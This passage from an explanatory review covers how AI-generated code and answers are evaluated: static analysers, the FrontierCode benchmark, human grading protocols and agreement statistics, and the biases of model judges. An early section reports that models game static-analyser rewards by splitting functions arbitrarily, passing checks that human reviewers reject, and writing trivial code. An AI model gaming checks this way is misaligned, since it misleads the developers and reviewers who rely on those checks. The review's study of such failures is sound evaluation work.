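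Telling agents to avoid bloated code improved their initial code but generally did not slow its decay. For GPT-5.5, such instructions lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints where all tests passed also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent.

### What happens when developers optimise one quality

That trade-off is easy to miss if a study measures only the quality it sets out to improve. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of techniques for making model-written code more readable, faster or more secure. Only 70 (11 per cent) measured any quality other than the one they targeted. Nearly three in ten of the reported improvements came with no information about whether the code still worked as often as before.

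Many of these techniques rely on a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and lists likely problems. If a developer rewards a model for keeping the number of problems low, and the analyser flags any function longer than 20 lines, the model can earn the reward by cutting an 80-line function into four arbitrary pieces, which may be harder to follow than the original. Kadam found that models exploit such signals. Some made corrections that passed the analyser's checks but did not satisfy human reviewers, and some trained on an automatic reward learned to write trivial code. Translation systems tuned to BLEU or COMET have the same problem.

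Kadam also compared ten techniques on four models, allowing each the same number of model calls. The baseline generated several programs and kept the one that ranked best, with the analyser's result counting heavily in the ranking. One of the ten techniques has the model repeatedly revise its code in response to the issues the analyser reports. It beat the baseline only by having fewer reported issues, and a model judge rated its code lower than the baseline's for all four models. A model judge has its own biases, but the disagreement is a good reason not to trust the analyser's count alone.

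The same technique also lowered the share of correct programs by up to 9.94 percentage points on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. But no technique clearly affected correctness on contest problems published after the models' training data ended, so part of the loss may be specific to HumanEval+, which the models had probably seen in training.

### FrontierCode's checks

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to grade many of these qualities together. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, which are meant to capture whether they would merge a patch.

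Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. They can concern speed, scope or design as well as correctness. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. A patch that meets them all is scored on the weighted share of all the rubric's criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

Ordinary tests and the project's own build and style checks cover part of the rubric. Four other methods cover things that such checks usually miss:

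- **The agent's own tests.** The grader runs them on the original, unfixed code, where they should fail. A test of the median function with the list 1, 2, 3 would pass on the version that forgets to sort odd-length lists, so it would be useless as evidence of a fix.
- **Scope limits.** The grader checks which files the patch changes and how many lines it adds. A language model can also check whether the changes stay within a particular part of a file.
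- **Adapted tests.** A language model edits the reference tests, or sometimes the program, so that differences such as function names don't cause a failure.
- **Model-graded style.** A language model reads the patch and grades it against a written criterion, for example on whether it follows the project's conventions.

A test can fail on the old code without checking anything useful, simply because it calls a function that the patch introduced. Adapting the tests could have let a correct Pylint patch pass even though it lacked the name `get_annotation`, but a model that edits tests might also hide a real failure. Lu and colleagues try to catch such problems in advance. Each task writer creates a deliberately bad solution that might pass and a valid but unusual one that might fail, then corrects the criteria if the bad one passes or the valid one fails.

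In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream, `std::cerr`. For now, the output is the same as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING`. If someone later changed the function to write to a file, the first line would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. A test of the current output can't detect this problem, but a blocker in the rubric rejects the patch. Another maintainer might have considered the flaw minor, so the score partly reflects the judgement of whoever wrote the criteria.

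At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4 per cent, and scored 51.8 per cent on the full set. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, 43 per cent more blockers, and new tasks on security and speed. It also has criteria for thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in a similar place nearby. The table compares scores on the two latest versions.

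| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The new version separates the models much more clearly. But so much changed at once that the lower scores can't be attributed to stricter quality standards alone. A score of 45.5 per cent also doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 45.5 per cent of the patches, because the score combines complete failures with partial marks for style. Cognition reports a separate pass rate for patches that clear every blocker.

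The reference solutions also needed review. Cognition often found unhandled cases in the changes that the projects had merged, and the reference solution now differs from the original change in 80 per cent of the tasks. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the project's own version.

Outsiders have few ways to check the results. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a guide to the benchmark, takes its scores from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents.

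The launch post states its main accuracy claim in two ways. In one place Lu and colleagues report an 81 per cent lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. In another they report 81 per cent fewer misclassification errors, which they define to include false negatives, than "other leading benchmarks". These two claims can describe very different improvements. If a benchmark made 10 false positives and 20 false negatives per 100 patches, removing 81 per cent of the false positives would reduce total errors by only 27 per cent.

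## How far can human grading be trusted?

FrontierCode takes its criteria from maintainers because they decide what gets merged. Researchers similarly rely on people when they check a metric against human ratings or a test suite against an engineer's verdict. Any systematic error in the human grading then carries over to the automatic grader.

### What people can judge

A pharmacist can recognise a good answer that nobody foresaw. If a model suggests a different medicine that is safe for children with asthma, an overlap metric would penalise the suggestion, but the pharmacist can check it and give credit. A person can also weigh qualities that nobody wrote down, for example by preferring a clear answer with a small omission to a complete one that few parents could follow.

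Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and game development. They first tried grading each project against a list of criteria, but work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. So they asked people whether a reasonable client would accept the work.

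### Four grading protocols

The table shows four common ways to collect human judgements of an answer to the first medicine question, where the leaflet allows the medicine from age six.

| Protocol | What the pharmacist does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Gives the answer 4 out of 5 | An average score for each model |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two answers | A win rate or a ranking |
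| Error spans | Highlights "from the age of four" as a major error | A list of errors and a weighted total |
| Rubric | Answers yes or no to "Does it warn about asthma?" | A result for each criterion |

Researchers have used direct scores more often than rankings. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, reviewed 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019, which contained 478 evaluations. Graders scored outputs one at a time in 207 of them and ranked several outputs in 72. Scores are easy to average, but one grader may give a 4 to an output that another would give a 3.

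Pairwise choice avoids this problem, since the grader only has to say which answer is better. Evaluators often convert the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> are the ratings of two models, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In a pairwise comparison, the answer that graders prefer may still be unusable. In the first Remote Labor Index results, the agents Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed nearly every project. But Manus scored 98 Elo points higher, which means that graders would be expected to prefer its work about 64 per cent of the time.

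Error spans are common in translation, where the best-known scheme is MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). A professional translator marks each error and gives it a category and a severity. With the weights mentioned earlier, 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one, a text with one major and two minor errors loses 7 points. A second translator can check each mark, which isn't possible with a score of "4 out of 5". The weights are only a convention, though. Five awkward phrases lose as many points as one wrong drug dose, and many readers would consider the wrong dose worse.

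A rubric makes graders look for things they might otherwise miss, but it also changes what they value. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected overall scores from two groups of paid online workers. One group first checked each answer for a list of errors, and its overall scores depended more on those errors than the other group's did.

### How to measure agreement

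The simplest measure of human grading's reliability is how often two graders agree, but it can be misleading. Suppose two pharmacists each judge 100 answers, marking each one fit or unfit to show a parent.

| | B: fit | B: unfit |
|---|---|---|
| **A: fit** | 85 | 5 |
| **A: unfit** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 answers. But each of them approves 90 per cent of the answers, so if they had handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

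$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each pharmacist had approved half the answers, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and the same 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The lower figure makes sense here because, of the 15 answers that at least one pharmacist called unfit, both called only five unfit.

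Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of graders and to scales with several points. Hosking and colleagues used a third statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and would put these two pharmacists' agreement at 0.88. An agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the study names the statistic.

### Carelessness and real disagreement

None of these statistics shows why people disagree. If one pharmacist scores three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, they rank the answers identically but never agree on a score, because the first is stricter.

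Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, examined why graders disagree. Three English teachers had rated short stories from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The researchers then brought two of them together to discuss 60 cases in which their ratings differed most. The teachers first rated these again without seeing their old scores, and in about 20 per cent of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating through a simple lapse. In other cases one teacher lacked background knowledge, or the two disagreed about whether slang counts as bad grammar when it suits the story. Discussion settled 80 per cent of the cases still in dispute, and the rest remained because the teachers differed in how strictly they graded.

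Each cause needs its own remedy. Lapses average out if more people grade each item. Graders need a clearer instruction about slang, and differences in strictness matter less if they compare outputs instead of scoring them. Extra graders don't resolve a real difference of taste, but they give a better estimate of how opinions are split. The teachers didn't discuss how enjoyable the stories were, because the researchers considered that too subjective to settle.

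### Untrained readers and crowd workers

Several older studies found that quick grading by untrained people missed large differences between texts. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 crowd workers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and judged whether a person or a machine had written them. Half the texts came from people. The workers were right 57.9 per cent of the time when the machine was GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and 49.9 per cent when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

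This doesn't prove that the workers were bad judges of quality, since GPT-3's texts may have been good. The reasons they gave are more worrying, because in a sample of 150 explanations, nearly twice as many comments were about form, such as spelling and style, as about content. GPT-3 already wrote fluently, so its mistakes were more likely to be in the content. Workers also cited the same feature, such as a spelling error, as evidence for opposite conclusions.

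Karpinska and colleagues found a similar weakness in quality ratings. They took 200 story prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a person and one by GPT-2, and had three crowd workers rate each story. They repeated the ratings of the human stories on three days with different workers. The table gives the average scores out of 5.

| Graders | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
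|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

On some days, workers who saw one story at a time rated GPT-2's stories about as relevant to the prompt as the human ones, while the teachers rated the human stories 1.28 points higher. Haste was part of the problem, as on average about 42 per cent of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds reading a story of up to 150 words and giving it four ratings. Stricter entry requirements, such as 10,000 approved tasks, hardly changed this.

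Expertise may not explain the teachers' whole advantage. They had rated all 200 human stories before they started on GPT-2's, so they had a standard in mind, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two stories. Workers who saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side rated them about two-thirds as far apart as the teachers did. Experts still seem necessary for judging some qualities, though. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites evidence that crowd workers find it very hard to judge whether a text is useful or repeats itself.

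### Criteria that nobody defined

Even careful graders can only answer the question they are given. Howcroft and colleagues found 204 names for criteria in the 165 papers they reviewed, which they reduced to 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" alone had 15 meanings, including grammar, readability, and how human the text seemed. More than half the papers defined none of their criteria. Some questions also combined several qualities, leaving graders to decide how much each should count.

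The figure of 71 is approximate, because the reviewers had trouble agreeing on what each paper had measured. When nine of them classified the criteria in the same ten papers, their agreement was only 0.12 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. Among the five who agreed most, it was 0.25.

Vague criteria make studies hard to compare. If one team reports a fluency score of 4.2 for its model's answers about medicine and another reports 3.8, the first team may have asked graders about grammar and the second about whether a parent could follow the advice.

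### Confidence and length

Graders who understand the question, pay attention and agree with one another can still be wrong if they all respond to the same misleading feature. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or with authority, and asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers more carefully themselves.

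| Tone | Answers with a factual error, crowd workers | Answers with a factual error, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers put the three groups in exactly the wrong order. The researchers' column is imprecise because it rests on about 50 or 60 answers per tone. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But chance can't easily explain the gap between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent.

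Inattention doesn't explain it well either. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers to the wrong question, and the workers rated them below the genuine answer more than 97 per cent of the time. They also marked those answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can be true. A bad first impression seems to have lowered their ratings of unrelated qualities.

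Factual errors affected overall scores even less. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, and by much more than factual errors did. Longer answers scored higher until they became repetitive. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions in which people preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one 39 per cent of the time, although 52 per cent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. The researchers in that study attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

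These biases could easily affect public voting sites such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Visitors have little reason to look anything up, so a confident but wrong answer such as "Yes, it's perfectly safe for children" may beat a correct one that sounds hesitant.

### Experts comparing professional work

Evaluators who can afford it now use graders from the relevant profession. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark based on real work from 44 occupations, including spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts from the relevant occupation graded 220 of the tasks. Each expert received the request, any supporting files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human professional, then ranked the work and explained their choices. Each model attempted every task three times, and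 three experts graded each attempt.

The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Two experts agreed on 71 per cent of verdicts.

Presentation affected these verdicts too. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares. When the team prompted GPT-5 to inspect its files and fix their layout, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The prompt also asked for checks on correctness, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain. Marking down a report full of black squares is reasonable, since a client would object too, but a win rate alone doesn't show how much of a model's lead comes from better content.

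Other experts then re-rated work by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23 per cent of these ratings, judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29 per cent, and judged it acceptable but weaker in most of the rest. Re-rating GPT-5's wins would presumably have reversed some of those too, so these results don't show that its score was too low.

### The Remote Labor Index

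Mazeika and colleagues judge an AI agent's work against an absolute standard. Their graders, a mix of trained workers and subject experts, compare the work with a freelancer's original version. They accept it if it meets the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version and a reasonable client would take it as the finished job. Three people grade each project separately, and the majority decides. The grading isn't blind, since the graders know which version is the freelancer's.

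In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The graders agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time in 2025, compared with 71 per cent for GDPval, but they rejected almost everything, so they would often have agreed by chance. The table shows the kappa calculation for both benchmarks.

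| Judgement | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: model or professional | 71% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Remote Labor Index: accept or reject | 94.4% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| Remote Labor Index: which of two agents did better | 56.9% | 33% | 0.36 |

The chance figures are rough. The first is based on the assumption that experts chose each side equally often with no ties, the second that each grader accepted 5 per cent of the work, and the third that all three verdicts were equally common. Under these assumptions, graders did about equally well on both benchmarks and considerably better than chance. On the last kind of judgement, most disagreements were between a preference and a tie, and graders picked opposite winners only 5.9 per cent of the time.

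### When there isn't time to check

Checking a long piece of work properly can take nearly as much skill as producing it, and graders have much less time. GDPval's experts spent an average of 109 minutes grading a task for the first time, about a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional takes to complete it. Graders for the Remote Labor Index had at most 20 minutes per project and used 11.4 on average, less than 1 per cent of the 28.9 hours the average project had taken the freelancer.

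Graders often needed only a few minutes in 2025, because the failures were obvious. Nearly 18 per cent of the agents' deliverables included corrupted files, and 36 per cent were incomplete. One video, for example, lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. A grader can reject work after finding one serious fault, but can't safely accept it without checking everything that matters, so grading gets harder as agents improve. A floor plan that looks professional might still have a staircase too steep to use, so the grader has to measure it.

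Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex, and suggested using more experienced graders and allowing more time. They also audited every deliverable that the graders had accepted. Manus had about six accepted projects to audit, but an agent that passes 41.3 per cent would have nearly 100.

Hosking and colleagues provide the best measurement of what hurried graders miss, using much shorter texts. They told workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Judging by the pay, a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers, each for seven kinds of error. For answers with no instruction about tone, the workers reported about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. The study didn't vary the time allowed, so some of that gap may reflect skill or motivation rather than haste.

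Slower reading helps only if graders know what to look for. In a study by Karpinska and colleagues, teachers spent longer on GPT-2 stories (87 seconds on average) than on human ones (70 seconds), partly because they were trying to work out what the "author" had meant by passages that made no sense.

### What makes human grading more reliable

Blinding prevents graders from favouring or punishing a model because of its name, but it is hard to do completely. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the file names, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Rewriting the outputs to remove these clues would have changed the work the experts were meant to judge.

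Short training has a modest effect on accuracy. Clark and colleagues tried three kinds on 1,170 new participants. Accuracy on GPT-3's texts rose to 52 per cent with written instructions, 53 per cent with pairs of human and machine texts, and 55 per cent with three practice texts and explanations. Only the last improvement was statistically significant. The practice texts also changed what people looked at, as the share of comments about content doubled to 50 per cent.

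Graders also need time to settle on a standard. The English teachers said this took them 10 to 20 stories, so an evaluator could discard each grader's first ratings or start everyone on the same practice set. Calibration items, whose correct grade the evaluator already knows, can show whether a grader is reliable, but they have to test the skill that matters. An item that pairs a question with an answer to a different one catches graders who aren't reading. To find out whether graders check facts, an evaluator could include a confident answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug.

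Using several graders reduces the effect of individual mistakes. Suppose every GDPval comparison had a right answer and each expert found it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two experts would then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 71 per cent implies that p is about 0.82. The majority of three such experts would be right about 92 per cent of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because experts tend to find the same cases difficult. A majority also does not protect against a bias that all three share, such as a preference for confident prose.

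Finally, graders should judge human work under the same conditions as AI work, to provide a baseline like the 68 per cent of human patches that METR's maintainers accepted. GDPval includes the professional's work in every blind comparison. In the Remote Labor Index, graders know which version is the freelancer's and use it as the standard, so they could be harsher on work they know comes from an AI. Researchers could test this by hiring a second freelancer for some of the projects and presenting the result as an agent's.

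## Can a language model do the grading?

GDPval's experts took 109 minutes on average to grade a task for the first time, while a model judge takes seconds. One of the judges tested in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, so an evaluator can grade every answer instead of a sample.

### What a model judge sees

*LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce code from language modelling research, uses a typical judge prompt. The judge receives the task, a reference function and the agent's function. It must look for faulty logic, unhandled edge cases and slips such as off-by-one errors, then choose one of three categories: wrong logic, right logic with subtle errors, or completely correct. It must also give two to four reasons. The near copy of the median function, which has a plus instead of a minus, probably belongs in the second category,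 but a judge could defend the first because the function returns wrong results for most lists of even length.

A judge can also work without a reference, relying on what it learned in training. It can score one answer at a time or choose between two. Choosing is better at separating similar answers. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models that scored programs from 1 to 5 gave a correct program and an incorrect one the same score about half the time. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Comparing every pair of 22 models takes 231 comparisons per question, while scoring them separately takes 22 scores.

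Judges can credit a paraphrase because they don't score it by counting matching words. "Kids should not take this drug" had a ROUGE-1 F1 of only 0.15 against the pharmacist's reference. A judge processes both sentences together with a question, such as whether they give the same advice. Changing "children" to "kids" then needn't count against the answer, while a missing "not" can be enough for the judge to reject it.

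### Agreement with people

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to establish the method. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, agreed with a person 85 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent between two people.

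These figures leave out ties, including pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. That removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, agreement was 66 and 63 per cent, where guessing would give 33. Agreement also ranged from about 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for very unequal ones, so the overall figure depends on which models are tested.

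Newer evidence comes from BALSAM, the Arabic benchmark on which BLEU and ROUGE did badly. Al-Matham and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate answers from 0 to 3, the scale their human raters had used. Gemini's average correlation with the human scores was 0.92, compared with 0.18 for BERTScore and less for BLEU and ROUGE. Even in creative writing, where ROUGE's correlation was negative, Gemini's was 0.82. On the full test set, Gemini ranked SILMA-9B, the terse model that had come first by word overlap, 17th of 22, and the human raters had ranked it 18th.

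The judge's correlation of 0.92 is also higher than the 0.75 between two human raters, but this overstates the judge's advantage because it was compared with the average of three people's ratings, which is steadier than one person's. If both figures describe single answers, a fourth rater as good as the other three would have a correlation of about 0.82 with that average, so the judge would lead by about 0.10 instead of 0.17.

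### Judging code without running it

Jiang and colleagues gave 26 models 5,352 pairs of programs, repairs or unit tests for programming contest problems. One of each pair was correct according to LiveCodeBench's test data, and the model had to identify it without running any code. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 82 per cent of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 80 per cent. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

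Deciding whether a single patch works seems harder. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) showed judges an issue from SWE-bench Verified and an agent's patch, with no reference and no access to the rest of the code. The table gives medians over 35 agents.

| Judge | Accepts patches that failed the tests | Rejects patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
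| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

If 60 of an agent's 100 patches were correct, GPT-6 Sol would, at these rates, accept about 47 of them and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. About a quarter of the patches it accepted would be wrong.

Some patches that failed may have been correct, because SWE-bench's tests can be very strict. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, examine 175 failed patches that at least two judges had accepted, and its assessment contradicted the test result for 41 of them. Adjusting for such disagreements lowered the judges' average false positive rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

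All three judges still ranked the 35 agents in roughly the right order, with a Kendall's τ of 0.71 to 0.79. They were less reliable at determining whether a new version of an agent beat the old one. One update to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate on the tests by 0.4 points, but GPT-5 mini's grades showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6.

Giving the model a reference answer probably helps. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a language model judge compared agents' fixes for operating system crashes with the developers' own fixes. It was about 90 per cent accurate when checked against a manual comparison covering 79 bugs.

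### Position

A judge with position bias favours an answer because it comes first, or because it comes second. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65 per cent of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46 per cent and Claude-v1 on 24 per cent.

This bias has shrunk a lot in the strongest models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50 per cent. The gap was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A judge with no gap could still change many verdicts when the order is swapped, if the changes favoured each position equally often.

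Some cheap models are much more sensitive to order. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the two summaries for 908 pairs, and for 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on only 142 pairs.

Soumik found almost no position bias in five judges, but the test used pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues' judges had already passed that test in 2023 by calling every such pair a tie. Order matters most when two answers differ but are close in quality, according to earlier work cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026). On Jiang and colleagues' code pairs, which are hard to tell apart, the order changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points.

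The usual remedy is to run the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes. This doubles the number of judge calls, but it identifies verdicts that are little better than guesses. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. The judges were right on 60 to 69 per cent of the pairs where the order did not change the verdict and on 47 to 51 per cent of those where it did.

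A model judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that one judge changed about 3 per cent of its verdicts on identical input, at settings meant to remove randomness. Li's judges, which ran at ordinary settings, changed 8 to 12 per cent of their verdicts on patches when asked again.

### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the same list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9 per cent of the time.

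Soumik used two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, one answer was nearly three times as long as the other but no better. In the second, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. A fair judge would call all of these pairs ties. Each score below is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share on which it preferred the other.

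| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting had the larger effect on four of the five judges. Every judge except GPT-4o chose Markdown 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, but two people who rated 30 of the pairs chose it only 57 per cent of the time.

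The evidence on whether length bias has shrunk is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* found practically no correlation between length and verdict for several recent models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores +0.40 in the table. The type of pair may explain the difference. In ordinary pairs one answer is usually better, so the judge can base its verdict on something other than length. The table is also based on only 50 length pairs.

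### A judge's own outputs

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 per cent higher. They had too little data to conclude that this was self-preference. A judge may also favour its own answers because they are better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out.

One way round this is to look only at failures. Li used records of web agents whose success human experts had already judged. A judge based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. The other graders also favoured Claude's failures, and the average gap across all 15 was 5.0 points, so the Claude judge's result is little evidence of self-preference. Every grader, including a Llama judge, was harder on Llama's failures than on other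 agents' failures. The strongest remaining evidence of self-preference is a Qwen judge that accepted Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often than other agents' successes, but with 14 such comparisons, one result like this could be chance. If these judges favour their own family, the effect is too small or too irregular to show up clearly.

### Confident wrong answers

A wrong answer can mislead a model that is grading it, even when the model can solve the problem itself. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from two weaker models, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 cases, including on a problem it could solve by itself. When prompted to work out its own solution first, it failed in 6 cases, sometimes by repeating a mistake from the answers it was grading. When it solved each problem before seeing the other answers and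 then used its solution as a reference, it failed in only 3.

Newer models resist this much better. A judge based on GPT-4o was right on 57 per cent of JudgeBench's pairs in 2024. By 2025, according to Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on the benchmark's coding problems, which is partly why they built a harder benchmark.

Confident claims about the work seem to have little effect on judges. Coding agents usually finish with a message describing what they have fixed. Li showed judges the same patches with and without this message, and for patches that had failed the tests, the acceptance rate changed by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, which is consistent with no effect. Other cues in the prompt can still mislead judges. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges choose between a good and a bad piece of code while the prompt contained an irrelevant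 cue, such as an appeal to authority. Accuracy rose when the cue pointed to the right option and fell when it pointed to the wrong one. On pairs of unit tests, a distracting cue reduced a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77 to 63 per cent.

### Do rubrics solve the problem?

"Is this good advice?" leaves the judge to decide what matters. A pharmacist can replace it with narrower questions about the first medicine: does the answer give the minimum age, halve the dose and warn about asthma? If criterion i has weight w<sub>i</sub>, and m<sub>i</sub> is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

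$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With weights of 2, 3 and 5, an answer that leaves out asthma scores 0.5. Two OpenAI benchmarks from 2025 work this way. For HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for medical conversations, and PaperBench divides the work of reproducing 20 research papers into 8,316 parts that a judge can grade separately. FrontierCode does something similar when a model grades a patch's style. As with error spans, an expert can check each verdict on its own.

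A rubric covers only what its author foresaw. Suppose the answer meets all three criteria and then adds, "If the fever doesn't go down, double the dose." It still scores 1. A fourth criterion against dangerous advice would catch this, but it would require the broad judgement the rubric was supposed to replace.

Generic rubrics have a weaker record than their popularity suggests. Soumik had judges score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before choosing between two answers. This rubric alone produced none of the study's statistically significant improvements. The largest, 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, came from combining the rubric with step-by-step reasoning and judging the answers in both orders. Reasoning alone added 7.3 points, so the rubric's share is unclear. The best combination of judge and method agreed with human labels 71 per cent of the time.

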